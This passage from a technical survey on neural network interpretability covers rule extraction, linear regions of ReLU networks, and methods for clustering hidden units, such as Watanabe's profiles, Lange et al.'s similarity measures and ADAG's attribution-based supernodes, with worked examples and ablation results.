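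Such general rules soon run out. On average, the first ten rules covered 30.2% of the configurations, the first 100 covered 47.8%, the first 1,000 covered 61.6%, and 10,000 covered only 84.4%. Thrun also writes that 11 rules cover more than half of the configurations, which does not fit these figures. The uncovered configurations lie near the curved boundary between safe and unsafe, while the rules describe boxes with straight sides.

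Every rule that Thrun's method accepts is true of the network, but the method can miss other true rules. It analyses one layer of weights at a time, so its intervals are still somewhat too wide in deeper networks, and each rule requires many runs of linear programming. The final rules describe the network as a whole, and the intervals for hidden units are only steps in proving them.

### Linear regions

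ReLU networks allow an exact description instead of bounds. For any input, each ReLU unit is either off and outputs zero, or on and outputs its weighted sum unchanged. As long as the same units stay on, the network is a linear function of its inputs. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, define a linear region as a connected set of inputs, as large as possible, on which the network is linear.

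The network with the output $A+B$ has two linear regions. When $x$ is below zero, only B is on and the output is $-x$. When $x$ is above zero, only A is on and the output is $x$. Within a region, one can calculate the exact output range for any range of inputs. The same is true for a single hidden unit or all the units in a cluster, because each unit is also linear on every region. Watanabe's networks have no linear regions because the sigmoid curve they use has no straight pieces.

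The drawback is the number of regions. Each region has its own pattern of units that are on and off, so a network with $N$ hidden units has at most $2^N$ regions. For a ReLU version of the municipal network, which has 40 hidden units, this limit is about 1.1 trillion.

Real networks may fall well short of the limit, but Montúfar and colleagues showed why depth can produce many regions from few units. They compare a layer to folding a sheet of paper. The absolute value folds the number line at zero, so −2 and 2 land on the same point and every later layer gives the same output for both. In the example above, the second layer (units C and D) folds the line again, and $C+D$ has four linear pieces. Ten such folds need 20 hidden units and produce 1,024 pieces, whereas a single hidden layer of 20 ReLU units produces at most 21 pieces from one input.

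These weights are chosen to make the number large. To look for folding in a trained network, Montúfar and colleagues took two training examples that gave a hidden unit similar activations and altered one until the activations were equal. They could then treat the two inputs as points in different regions that the unit maps to the same value.

Folding makes it hard for any method to explain which input range leads to which output range. For the output $A+B$, a value between 1 and 2 can come from an input between −2 and −1 or between 1 and 2. After ten folds, one output interval can come from 1,024 separate input intervals. A complete list would be correct but too long to be useful as an explanation.

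Proving a single rule can also be very slow. In *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, Wurm (2025) studied rules of the form "if the input satisfies this condition, the output satisfies that one", which must hold for every input. Checking such rules for ReLU networks is co-NP-complete, even if the conditions are simple intervals. This means that a false rule always has a short disproof, such as one input that violates it, but no known method quickly confirms every true rule, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

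Wurm's proof translates a logical puzzle known to be hard into a network and a rule, so that the rule holds exactly when the puzzle has no solution. The result therefore concerns the worst case, and many rules about other networks may be easy to check. Wurm knew of no earlier attempt to verify extracted rules, but Thrun's method had verified some in the 1990s. Thrun's method avoids the worst case by leaving undecided the rules it cannot prove.

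Wurm also considers guarantees about direction, called monotonicity rules, which state that the network's chosen class never changes when certain inputs, or weighted sums of inputs, increase. Checking these rules is also co-NP-complete. A positive correlation, by contrast, is quick to compute because it describes only the general tendency in the data and allows exceptions.

### Rules from activation values

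Many researchers have settled for rules that fit the data, without proving that they hold for every input. In *NeuroRule*, Lu, Setiono and Liu (1995) extracted such rules by grouping the activation values of each hidden unit. Each group contains similar values of one unit, whereas Watanabe's clusters contain similar units.

In their main example, Lu and colleagues generated 1,000 artificial records of people, with attributes such as salary, commission and age. A person belongs to Group A in three cases:

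- under 40, with a salary from 50,000 to 100,000
- from 40 to under 60, with a salary from 75,000 to 125,000
- 60 or over, with a salary from 25,000 to 75,000

Everyone else belongs to Group B. The researchers divided each numerical attribute into intervals, encoded them as 86 binary inputs, and trained a network with four hidden units. They then removed links as long as accuracy stayed above 90%. This left 17 of the original 386 links and three of the four hidden units.

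The next step replaces each activation with the average of its group. The first unit had three groups of activations, with averages of −1, 0 and 1. The second had two groups, at 0 and 1, and the third had three, at −1, 0.24 and 1. That leaves only 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 combinations, so one can calculate the output for each and list the combinations that lead to Group A. One resulting rule is that the output is Group A when the second unit is at 0 and the third is at −1.

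Finally, the method finds the inputs that produce these values. The second unit is 0 for people under 40 with a salary below 100,000, and the third is −1 for people without a commission. Together, these conditions give a rule about the original attributes, which places anyone under 40 with a salary below 100,000 and no commission in Group A. In this data, only people with salaries of at least 75,000 have no commission, so the rule covers salaries from 75,000 to 100,000.

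This is the kind of statement that a profile cannot provide. It gives a range for each hidden unit and for the whole network. Together, the four rules were equivalent to the definition of Group A, while C4.5, a widely used decision-tree program, produced 18 rules from the same data.

The comparison favours the network, however, because Lu and colleagues had already divided the salaries at multiples of 25,000 and the ages at multiples of ten. Every boundary in the definition of Group A is one of these dividing points. C4.5 had to find the boundaries itself and arrived at values such as 98,469. If the true boundary had been 90,000, the network's rules could not have included it.

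The search also becomes harder as the number of inputs grows, because a hidden unit with $n$ binary inputs can receive $2^n$ different patterns. The method therefore depends on removing most of the links first. For units that still have too many inputs, Setiono (1997), in *Extracting Rules from Neural Networks by Pruning and Hidden-Unit Splitting*, trained another small network to predict the unit's activation group and extracted rules from that network. These rules describe the second network, which only approximates the original unit and may differ from it.

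Lu and colleagues used networks with one hidden layer. *DeepRED* (Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, 2016) extended an earlier method based on decision trees to networks with several hidden layers. The algorithm first builds a tree that predicts the output from the activations in the last hidden layer, with conditions such as "unit 2 is above 0.5". For each condition, it builds another tree that predicts the condition from the activations in the previous layer, and it repeats this until it reaches the inputs. It then replaces each condition with the rules that predict it, so the final rules contain only inputs.

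The substitution can produce an enormous number of rules. Of 141 runs on five networks, 65 failed, 54 because they exceeded the memory limit of about 10 gigabytes and 11 because they took longer than 24 hours. The worst case was a network with 784 inputs that recognises the handwritten digit 1. Only 4 of its 21 runs succeeded, all after unimportant inputs were removed, although the network had only 15 units in its two hidden layers.

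Using the hidden layers gave DeepRED a clear advantage in one test. Zilke and colleagues built a network that determines whether the number of ones among eight inputs is odd or even. From 150 of the 256 possible inputs, DeepRED extracted rules that reproduced the network perfectly. A decision tree built only from the inputs and the network's outputs did no better than chance on new inputs. The perfect rule set is accurate but explains little, because it has 128 rules with eight conditions each. For another network, trained on a task that suits decision trees, the simple tree gave better rules than DeepRED.

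Rules of this type can express relationships that a correlation fails to capture. *xDNN(ASP)* (2026) also learns rules layer by layer. In one of its examples, a condition in the next layer holds if a hidden unit's activation is at most 0.223 or above 0.746, and fails in between. This has the same shape as $A+B$, which is high at both ends of the input and low in the middle. A straight line fitted to such data can be almost flat.

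The guarantee, however, covers only the examples in the data. A decision tree trained on the five values of $x$ in the earlier example might learn that $A+B$ is at least 1 whenever A is above 0.5. This rule is correct for all five values but fails at $x=0.7$, where A and $A+B$ are both 0.7. *Prophecy* (2025) presents a tool that addresses this by first extracting rules about neuron activations and checking them statistically, with the option to prove them afterwards.

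Papers disagree about whether rule extraction scales to large networks. *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* introduces ECLAIRE, a polynomial-time algorithm, and reports that it can handle large networks and training sets. *NEUROLOGIC* (2025) describes matching value ranges in each layer to input features as a core challenge, and argues that methods of this kind typically work only for very small networks because the number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of attributes. Both can be right, since an algorithm can quickly produce rules that approximate a network without searching for the best ones or proving any of them.

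Even a fast algorithm can find short rules only if they exist. *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020) used rules that require at least M out of N conditions to hold, and measured how accurate they could be at each level of complexity. For the internal layers of image networks, often no rules were both simple and accurate enough. This suggests that the difficulty lies partly in what the hidden units compute.

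One workaround is to build a network whose rules are easier to find. *Bern2Edge* (2026) replaces the usual fixed curve in each unit with a learned polynomial curve and derives candidate rules from the shape of that curve, instead of propagating intervals or learning trees. This does not help explain an existing ReLU or sigmoid network.

### Ranges observed in the data

The simplest way to attach a range to a cluster is to select the samples on which it is strongly active and report their inputs and outputs. For the network with the output $A+B$, counting any activation above zero as active, this gives:

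| Active | Inputs observed | Outputs observed |
|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| Unit B | −2, −1 | 1, 2 |
| A or B | −2, −1, 1, 2 | 1, 2 |

The first two rows show that the units respond to opposite halves of the input and produce the same outputs, which the profiles hid. The last row describes both units as a cluster. If an analyst shortened its list of inputs to "from −2 to 2", the range would include zero, where neither unit is active. A histogram would show this gap.

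*BIRDNet* (2026) applies a similar idea to classification networks. Each unit in the first hidden layer represents an if-then relationship between two inputs. For each unit, BIRDNet calculates the lift of every class, which is how often the class occurs among new samples that activate the unit, divided by how often it occurs overall. In the example, the output is at least 1 on every sample that activates A, but also on 80% of all samples, so the lift is only 1.25.

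The evidence is statistical, but its strength can be quantified. If 300 new, independently drawn samples all fall within the stated range, then with 95% confidence fewer than about 1% of cases fall outside it. This holds only for data from the same source, and a particular rare input may still fall outside the range. Each sample requires one pass through the network, so the method remains practical for deep networks and works equally well for a unit, a cluster or the whole network.

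With many inputs, giving a separate range for each one can be misleading. In NeuroRule's data, Group A includes people of all ages, with salaries from 25,000 to 125,000. From those two ranges, a reader could wrongly conclude that a 30-year-old with a salary of 120,000 belongs to Group A. The rules avoid this error because they pair each age range with a salary range.

There is a further difficulty with the phrase "what range of output" a cluster maps to, because the output also depends on the units outside the cluster. Take unit A by itself, with an activation between 1 and 2. The range of the output $A+B$ depends on what one assumes about B:

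| Assumption about B | Output range |
|---|---|
| B takes the values that occur together with this activation of A | 1 to 2 |
| B stays at its average, 0.6 | 1.6 to 2.6 |
| B can take any value between 0 and 2 | 1 to 4 |

The first answer comes from observing the data, the second from an experiment that fixes the other units at their averages, and the third from interval propagation starting from the hidden units. All three are correct, but for different questions. The second and third include outputs that the network never produces for inputs between −2 and 2. A claim about a cluster's output range is therefore incomplete unless it states what values the other units take.

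### From groups of activations back to groups of inputs

One can group samples by their activations and look for what the inputs in each group have in common, rather than choosing a unit and looking for its inputs. Berisha, Mehnert and Condurache (2025) did this in *Efficient Data Driven Mixture-of-Expert Extraction from Trained Networks* to make vision transformers faster. These image models cut an image into patches and represent each patch by a list of numbers called a token.

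For each layer, Berisha and colleagues recorded the activations of the MLP's hidden units on many tokens. They grouped tokens with similar activations, using an algorithm that determines the number of groups from the data. Within each group, they selected the hidden units whose activations vary most, until the selected units accounted for 80% of the variance. These units form an "expert", a smaller network that handles only that kind of token. A unit can belong to several experts.

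The researchers know which input produced each activation, so they can collect each group's inputs and use them to choose an expert for a new token. They assume each collection is spherical, meaning it spreads equally in all directions around its centre, and represent it by its average. The method sends a new token to the expert whose average input has the highest cosine similarity to that token.

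Berisha and colleagues made this assumption for speed and relied on further training to correct the errors. The assumption also removes information about range, because the method stores the centre of a sphere but not its radius. Cosine similarity ignores vector length, so the method treats a token vector and one twice as long as equally good matches. The result therefore describes a typical input but doesn't show where the group ends.

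The averages were still useful for choosing which experts to send tokens to. In the largest model, the method cut computation by 36.3%, and accuracy fell from 81.7% to 80.1% after further training. When the researchers sent tokens to experts at random instead, accuracy was 77.7%. The difference of 2.4 percentage points roughly measures how much the average inputs contribute, though further training may have compensated for some of the bad assignments.

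The algorithm also found no groups in the first six of the model's twelve layers. The groups in the seventh were indistinct, with cosine similarities above 0.8 between the average inputs of several experts. Only the last layer had some experts whose average inputs were nearly at right angles to those of most others.

These inputs are the tokens that enter one MLP after earlier layers have processed them, not ranges of pixels. Berisha and colleagues justify going back from activations to inputs by arguing that linear transformations preserve clusters. That is plausible for the single linear step between an MLP's input and its hidden units, but folding can break the connection over several layers. In the network with the output $A+B$, the inputs that produce an output of 2 are −2 and 2, but their average, 0, produces an output of 0.

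## Should units be grouped by what drives them or by what they affect?

The answer depends on what the clusters are for. Finding out what a network picks up from its input requires grouping units that respond to the same things, while changing its output requires grouping units that push the output in the same direction. Watanabe's profile puts both kinds of information in one list, which is harmless if the two groupings roughly match, but they mostly didn't in a 2022 comparison on more than 300 digit-recognition networks.

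### Upstream and downstream similarity

Two units have upstream similarity if they respond in similar ways to changes in the input. They have downstream similarity if changes in their activations affect the output in similar ways. A small network illustrates the difference. It has two independent inputs, $x$ and $z$, each equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability, three hidden units, which are linear for simplicity, and two outputs.

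| | Activation | Weight to output 1 | Weight to output 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit K | $x$ | 1 | 0 |
| Unit L | $x$ | 0 | 1 |
| Unit M | $z$ | 1 | 0 |

Units can correctly be grouped either by what drives them, which puts K with L because both copy $x$, or by what they affect, which puts K with M because both feed only output 1.

Watanabe's profiles do not reflect both facts, even though they contain correlations with the outputs. Output 1 is $x+z$ and output 2 is $x$, so K's correlations with $x$, $z$, output 1 and output 2 are (1, 0, 0.71, 1), and L's are the same. Like unit R in the earlier example, K correlates perfectly with an output it has no link to, in this case output 2.

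Two units with the same activations on every sample get the same profile, whatever they connect to, so the correlations with the outputs are also upstream information. The ablation measures in the group's earlier papers did contain downstream information.

The output correlations also have little weight in the clustering. If two units in the digit experiment differ by 0.2 in each of the 196 pixel correlations, they would have to differ by about 0.89 in each of the ten output correlations for the outputs to contribute as much as the pixels to the squared distance.

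### Eight measures on handwritten digits

In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) measured the two kinds of similarity separately and checked whether they lead to the same clusters. They used four basic measures. In the table, $h_i$ is the activation of unit $i$, $y$ is the list of outputs, $L$ is the loss (the error that training reduces), and a bar means an average over images.

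| Measure | Kind | Formula | What makes two units similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance | Upstream | $\operatorname{cov}(h_i,h_j)$ | Their activations rise and fall together across images |
| Input sensitivity | Upstream | $\overline{\nabla_x h_i\cdot\nabla_x h_j}$ | The same small changes to an image affect both |
| Output sensitivity | Downstream | $\overline{\frac{\partial y}{\partial h_i}\cdot\frac{\partial y}{\partial h_j}}$ | Small changes in either one alter the same outputs |
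| Loss Hessian | Downstream | $\overline{\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial h_i\,\partial h_j}}$ | The effect of one on the loss depends on the activation of the other |

All four measures take the absolute value of the result, so units with exactly opposite behaviour count as similar, as they do in Watanabe's work. Each measure also has a version rescaled to run from 0 to 1, which makes eight measures in total.

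To turn similarities into clusters, Lange and colleagues maximised a modularity score from network science. Add up each unit's similarities to all other units, and then add up these sums to get a grand total. For a cluster $c$, let $s_c$ be the share of the grand total that comes from similarities between its own members, and let $a_c$ be the share that comes from all the similarities of its members, inside and outside the cluster. The score is

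$$Q=\sum_c\big(s_c-a_c^2\big)$$

The term $a_c^2$ is the share expected inside the cluster if similarity were spread at random. For example, suppose four units form two pairs, with a similarity of 0.9 within each pair and 0.1 between units from different pairs. If each pair is a cluster, both have $s_c=0.41$ and $a_c=0.5$, so $Q=2\times(0.41-0.25)=0.32$. A single cluster of all four gives $Q=1-1=0$, and four separate units give $Q=-0.25$. Maximising $Q$ therefore also determines the number of clusters, whereas with Ward's method the analyst has to decide where to cut the tree. Finding the best division exactly is too slow, so the researchers used an approximate search that starts from a quick division and then moves randomly chosen units between clusters.

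For the first version of the paper, in March 2022, Lange and colleagues trained 270 networks on the MNIST digits, nine in each of 30 training settings. The settings differed in the penalty on the weights or in the amount of dropout, a technique that switches off randomly chosen units during training. Each network had 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 64 ReLU units. They discarded 21 networks that recognised fewer than 80% of the test digits and clustered each layer of the remaining 249 separately. The search rarely used more than six clusters for a layer of 64 units. For the published version in June, they added 45 wider networks, with 256 units per layer, and 45 deeper ones, with five hidden layers.

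Lange and colleagues had expected all the measures to give similar clusters. Of the 28 pairs of measures, 12 combine two upstream or two downstream measures, and these usually agreed well about which units belong together. The other 16 combine an upstream measure with a downstream one, and these agreed little. They scored agreement from 0 to 1 but published the averages only as colours in a chart, so the exact size of the gap isn't reported. The gap persisted in the wider and deeper networks.

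A reviewer raised the possibility that two different divisions might describe the same similarities equally well, so the researchers took the clusters from one measure and calculated their modularity score under another. As before, clusters transferred better between measures of the same kind than between measures of different kinds.

Much of the agreement among the downstream measures was already present in untrained networks with random weights, so it doesn't reflect anything the networks learned. Agreement among the upstream measures appeared only after training, and it was weak in networks with little regularisation. Training slightly raised the agreement between upstream and downstream clusters.

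The researchers had expected dropout to lower the modularity score by spreading each function over many units, but in the original networks it raised the score more than the weight penalties did. It made groups of units behave almost identically, presumably so that one could replace another that was switched off. A high score can therefore result from duplicated units, even if the network has not divided its task into parts.

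Digit recognition may not have meaningful parts. Lange and colleagues thought it plausible that the two kinds of clusters would agree better in larger networks trained on more structured tasks. But their result shows that, at least for this task, an analyst who clusters units by one kind of similarity can't assume that the clusters also describe the other.

### Why text needs a profile for each prompt

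A correlation with an input makes sense only if that input means the same thing in every sample. In Watanabe's digit experiment, input 5 is always the same pixel, and in the price experiment, each input is always the price of one vegetable a fixed number of months earlier. In text, the word at a given position changes from sample to sample. The fifth word of "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" is "of", but the fifth word of "The weather in Dallas was mild" is "was". An average over position 5 would mix unrelated words.

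If all the prompts follow the same template, the positions roughly match. But words have no numerical value, so "Dallas" can't be above or below the average city. The likely outputs also differ, since the leading candidates include "Austin" and "Texas" after the question about Dallas, but "Sacramento" and "California" after the same question about Los Angeles.

The solution is to compare two units on one prompt at a time, where both receive the same words and affect the same candidates, and then average the similarities over prompts. Lange's input sensitivity already compares the units' gradients on each image before averaging.

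### Attribution profiles

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, April 2026) applied this idea to language models. ADAG is an automatic procedure that finds the neurons behind a model's answer, groups them and labels each group in English. The researchers, from Stanford University and the research organisation Transluce, mostly used the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B.

The procedure starts from the model's five most likely next tokens (words or pieces of words). Each has a logit, a score that the model converts into a probability. ADAG keeps only the neurons that account for more than 0.5% of the sum of these five logits, so it doesn't have to cluster every neuron in the model.

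Each remaining neuron gets a profile in two parts for each prompt. The input attribution estimates how much each token in the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation, and the output contribution estimates how much the neuron contributed to each logit:

$$a_i(f)=x_i\cdot\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i},\qquad c_j(f)=f\,\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial f}$$

Here $f$ is the neuron's activation, $x_i$ is the list of numbers that represents token $i$, and $y_j$ is the logit of candidate $j$. The derivatives measure how much one quantity changes for a small change in another. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3, and a small increase in it raises the logit of "Austin" by 0.2 per unit and lowers the logit of "Texas" by 0.1 per unit. Its output contributions are then 0.6 for "Austin" and −0.3 for "Texas".

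Unlike K and L, two neurons with the same activations but different connections get different output contributions. The second part of the profile therefore does measure downstream effects, although it estimates them without ablation.

Ordinary derivatives describe only small changes, and a language model is far from linear. Arora and colleagues therefore calculate the derivatives in a simplified version of the model, which treats each nonlinear step as multiplication by a number that is fixed for a given prompt. In this version, the contributions of all the numbers in a layer's internal state add up exactly to the logit. But the simplification also holds fixed how strongly the model attends to each earlier word, so if a neuron matters because it directs the model's attention to the word "Dallas", the method does not count that effect.

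Researchers usually describe a neuron by the words on which it is most active and the words it directly promotes. Arora and colleagues tested whether such local information is enough. They drew 128 neurons at random from each layer of the model, found the 20 excerpts from 1,000 web documents that activated each neuron most strongly, and calculated how much of the input attribution fell on nearby tokens. The eight preceding tokens explained neurons well only in the first three layers.

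A neuron can also affect the output far from its own position. For more than half of the predicted tokens, the first-layer neuron that contributed most was at an earlier position in the text. A neuron's profile should therefore cover the whole prompt.

These attributions leave out the special marker at the start of every text. In later layers, the marker receives most of the input attribution, probably because the model assigns it attention that is not needed elsewhere. For a late neuron, the profile therefore shows only how the rest of the attribution is divided among the actual words.

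### Combining the two similarities

To compare two neurons on a prompt, ADAG calculates the cosine similarity of their input attributions and that of their output contributions. It sets negative values to zero, which gives an upstream similarity $A$ and a downstream similarity $C$, and combines them by their harmonic mean:

$$s=\frac{2AC}{A+C}$$

The harmonic mean is high only if both numbers are high, as these invented cases show.

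| Cosine of input attributions | Cosine of output contributions | Harmonic mean after removing negatives | Ordinary mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.2 |

ADAG groups neurons together only if they are similar in both what drives them and what they affect, so it would not put K in a cluster with L or M.

The final similarity of two neurons is the average of $s$ over only the prompts on which both passed the 0.5% threshold. This can make the neurons look more alike than they are. If one neuron matters only for the Dallas prompt and another matters for every city, their similarity depends entirely on how they behave on the Dallas prompt.

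Spectral clustering then uses the table of similarities to group the neurons. It treats each similarity as the strength of a link between two neurons and uses the eigenvectors of a matrix built from these links to give each neuron a short list of coordinates, so that strongly linked neurons end up close together. A standard algorithm, k-means, then divides the neurons into the number of clusters the analyst has chosen. Arora and colleagues call each cluster a supernode. Earlier researchers had mostly formed supernodes by hand.

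### Opposing effects in the state-capitals task

The main test used questions of the form "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which require the model to get from the city to the state and then to its capital. Arora and colleagues compared their clustering with several alternatives on three criteria. The first is the share of pairs of neurons within clusters whose contributions to the output have opposite signs for every candidate. The second is how unequal the cluster sizes are, measured by their standard deviation divided by their average. The third is the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high if neurons are much more similar to their own cluster than to the nearest other one.

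Each cell gives the result for 16 clusters, then for 64.

| Method | Fully opposing pairs | Inequality of sizes | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic mean, as in ADAG | 0.1%, 0.0% | 0.34, 0.39 | 0.07, 0.19 |
| Ordinary mean, negatives set to zero | 1.3%, 0.5% | 0.25, 0.40 | −0.10, 0.14 |
| Ordinary mean, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 0.2%, 1.5% | 0.47, 0.54 | 0.09, 0.04 |
| Harmonic mean without normalisation | 1.3%, 11.7% | 1.91, 3.05 | 0.09, 0.20 |
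| Ward's method | 14.6%, 12.4% | 3.28, 5.18 | −0.08, −0.05 |

Arora and colleagues chose the criterion on which their method clearly outperforms Ward's, and they built their similarity measure to meet it. They wanted clusters without opposing output effects, and their measure gives a similarity of zero to any two neurons whose output contributions point in opposing directions. A low percentage confirms that the method does what they intended, but it doesn't show that the clusters are better in general. The criterion is also lenient, since a pair that disagrees on four candidates out of five doesn't count as opposing.

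The cluster sizes help explain the result of Ward's method. With 16 clusters, an inequality of 3.28 is possible only if the largest cluster holds roughly 70% of the neurons or more. At that inequality, about 70% of all neuron pairs share a cluster, so the 14.6% describes the whole circuit more than any division of it. Arora and colleagues applied Ward's method to profiles joined end to end and do not mention sign alignment, so they did not test Watanabe's full procedure. Sign alignment would probably have raised the percentage, because it is meant to bring opposite profiles together.

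The harmonic mean accounts for little of the difference. An ordinary mean of the two similarities, with the same kind of spectral clustering, produced at most 1.5% opposing pairs. Normalisation, which adjusts for some neurons having much stronger links than others, seems to matter more. Without it, the harmonic method formed very unequal clusters, and its share of opposing pairs rose to 11.7% at 64 clusters, close to Ward's 12.4%.

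All the silhouette scores are low. Even in ADAG's 64 clusters, which score 0.19, many neurons would fit almost as well in a neighbouring cluster.

### Writing and scoring the labels

After clustering, ADAG averages the profiles of each cluster's members, separately for each prompt. This average serves the same purpose as Watanabe's centroid, but a list of attributions for dozens of prompts is hard to read, so language models turn it into words. For the input side, one model receives the prompts with the most influential tokens highlighted and writes a description. A second model receives only the description and the plain prompts, and predicts each token's attribution. The description's score is the correlation between these predictions and the true values. The output side works the same way, with the candidate next tokens in place of the prompt's tokens. ADAG generates several descriptions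 and keeps the highest-scoring one.

To compare these descriptions with human ones, the researchers used eight hand-built clusters for the Dallas question. An expert described each cluster from the same information the models received.

| | Human | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, average score | 0.779 | 0.774 |
| Outputs, average score | 0.648 | 0.812 |

The averages hide large differences. For the inputs of the cluster that makes the model say "Austin", the human scored 0.665 and the language model 0.437. For the outputs of the cluster that represents the word "state", the human scored 0.477 and the language model 0.810.

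The comparison gives the language models an advantage. Their result is the best of 20 descriptions, selected by the same score shown in the table. Arora and colleagues found that going from five descriptions to 20 raised the input scores substantially, so a human with 20 attempts might have done better too. On the output side, Claude Haiku 4.5 both wrote the descriptions and made the predictions, which may raise the scores of descriptions in a style that suits it.

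A final model shortens each cluster's descriptions to a label of one to three words, and this step is less reliable than the scores suggest. The paper gives two lists of labels for the 64 clusters from the capitals task. Cluster 0 is "western state capitals" in one list and "Montana capitals" in the other, and cluster 39 is "small state names" in one and "Delaware Wyoming" in the other. A reader would get quite different ideas of a cluster's role from the two lists.

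### What the clusters do when ablated

The researchers ablated each cluster in the capitals task by setting its neurons' activations to zero. For the Dallas question, the model normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Ablating the cluster labelled "capital city first token" made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%, as if the model had completed only the first half of the reasoning. Ablating the cluster labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Most of the other clusters had almost no effect.

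The roles only partly carry over to other cities. For the question about Los Angeles, ablating "capital city first token" again made the state the top answer. But ablating the cluster labelled "Los Angeles California" left "Sacramento" at 89.1%, only a few points below its level under most other ablations. A label may correctly describe what a cluster responds to even if the model doesn't need that cluster to answer.

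The arithmetic task was a harder case. Arora and colleagues traced the model's answers to all 10,000 additions of two numbers in their dataset and divided the neurons into 256 clusters. They could then plot a cluster's attribution for every pair of numbers, with one number on each axis. These plots show ranges of input values, which Watanabe's profiles could not. One cluster, labelled "sums near 42", contributes mainly when the sum is around 40 or around 140. Another contributes when the sum is even.

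For 18 + 24, neither ablating any single cluster nor doubling its activations changed the top answer. Under most ablations, including that of "sums near 42", the probability of "42" stayed above 90%. The largest drop, to 70.3%, came from a cluster labelled "correct large addition". Some smaller effects fit the labels. When the researchers ablated the cluster for even sums, the odd numbers 41 and 43 appeared among the top answers, with probabilities of 2.8% and 1.5%.

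The likely reason is that the model adds using many overlapping rules of thumb, as earlier research on the same kind of problem found, so the remaining clusters can make up for the loss of one. Dividing the neurons into 256 clusters may also have separated some that do the same work. Requiring members of a cluster to match both upstream and downstream makes this more likely, because two neurons can respond to different inputs but support the same answer.

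### Two treatments of sign

Watanabe and Arora also disagree about which opposites should be grouped together. The table shows three linear units that share one input $x$ and one output. The output is the sum of their weighted activations, $1.5x$. The last two columns are for $x=1$.

| | Activation | Outgoing weight | Watanabe's profile | Input attribution | Output contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
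| Unit U | $x$ | 1 | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Unit V | $-x$ | −1 | (−1, −1) | −1 | 1 |
| Unit W | $x$ | −0.5 | (1, 1) | 1 | −0.5 |

Watanabe calls it "natural" to treat U and V as having the same role, and sign alignment makes their profiles identical. Grouping them together suits a description of what the network represents, because anyone who knows U's activation can calculate V's. A separate cluster for V would enlarge the picture without adding information.

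The procedure also merges U with W, which is harder to justify. These units have the same activations and therefore the same correlations, but U raises the output and W lowers it. Lange's measures would not separate them either, because they ignore the signs of the effects.

ADAG puts all three units in different clusters. Arora and colleagues separate units with opposing output effects, such as U and W, because grouping them weakens steering, which means changing a model's output by changing the activations of chosen units. Setting U to zero lowers the output from 1.5 to 0.5, but setting both U and W to zero lowers it only to 1 because their effects partly cancel.

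Steering by multiplying activations, as Arora and colleagues do, gives no such reason to separate U from V. Setting both to zero lowers the output from 1.5 to −0.5, twice the change from U alone. ADAG separates them because their input attributions have opposite signs. This helps with the labels, since in a shared cluster the two attributions would cancel in the average and leave nothing to describe. Separating them would also help someone who steers by adding the same amount to every activation, because adding 1 to U raises the output by 1 and adding 1 to V lowers it by 1.

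The capitals task shows why the direction of a cluster's effect on the output matters. When the correct answer was "Atlanta", the model's top answer was "Georgia" under all but one of the ablations that Arora and colleagues list. Ablating the cluster labelled "state name bias" lowered "Georgia" to 34.0% and made "Atlanta" the top answer, with 43.6%. If that cluster had also contained neurons that suppress state names, ablating it would have corrected the answer less effectively or not at all.

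## How can one test whether a cluster is real?

A clustering algorithm returns clusters even when the data contain no groups. Suppose the correlations between a network's hidden units and its only input are evenly spaced between 0 and 1, with no gap separating one set of units from another. An algorithm that has to produce two clusters will still split the units near 0.5, which reduces the squared distances within clusters by 75% compared with a single cluster. Four clusters reduce them by 94%. Ward's method would also produce a plausible-looking tree for these units, and an analyst could find a description for every branch.

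To check whether a cluster reflects how the network is organised, one can compare the clustering with that of a scrambled network (a null model), intervene on the cluster and see whether the network's behaviour changes as expected, or see whether the cluster reappears after retraining or in different coordinates. A cluster can pass one of these tests and fail another.

### Shuffling the weights

In *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), Daniel Filan's group at UC Berkeley developed a null model for clusters of strongly connected units. They treat a network as a graph whose nodes are its units, including the inputs and outputs. The strength of a link is the absolute value of its weight, so the graph omits the biases and the signs of the weights.

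A good cluster in this graph has strong links inside and weak links to the outside. For a division into clusters $X_1,\dots,X_k$, the normalised cut, or n-cut, measures this as

$$\text{n-cut}(X_1,\dots,X_k)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{W(X_i,\bar X_i)}{\operatorname{vol}(X_i)}$$

Here $W(X_i,\bar X_i)$ is the total strength of the links that leave cluster $X_i$. The volume, $\operatorname{vol}(X_i)$, adds up the strengths of all the links of each unit in the cluster, so a link between two members counts twice.

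For example, suppose inputs $a$ and $b$ feed two hidden units, $g$ and $h$. The links $a$–$g$ and $b$–$h$ have a strength of 0.9, and the links $a$–$h$ and $b$–$g$ have a strength of 0.1. The links that leave the cluster $\{a,g\}$ add up to 0.2. Its volume is 2, because the links of each of its two nodes add up to 1. The ratio of outgoing links to volume is therefore 0.1. It is the same for $\{b,h\}$, so the n-cut is 0.2. If all four links were equally strong, the n-cut would be 1. Dividing the n-cut by the number of clusters gives the average share of a cluster's link strength that leads outside, which is 10% in the first case and 50% in the second.

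To look for the division with the lowest n-cut, the group used spectral clustering, as ADAG does.

A low n-cut alone is weak evidence that a cluster is real, because a network with a few strong links and many weak ones can always be divided by cutting mostly weak links, wherever the strong ones are. The group therefore compared each trained network with copies that had the same weights in different positions.

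They trained networks with four hidden layers of 256 units on small images, then gradually removed 90% of the weights while training continued. They chose pruning because pressure to save connections may be a cause of modularity in biology. They divided each network into four clusters, then made 320 copies of it with the weights shuffled within each layer and clustered each copy in the same way. If the weights were arranged randomly, the trained network would have a lower n-cut than all its copies less than once in 320 cases.

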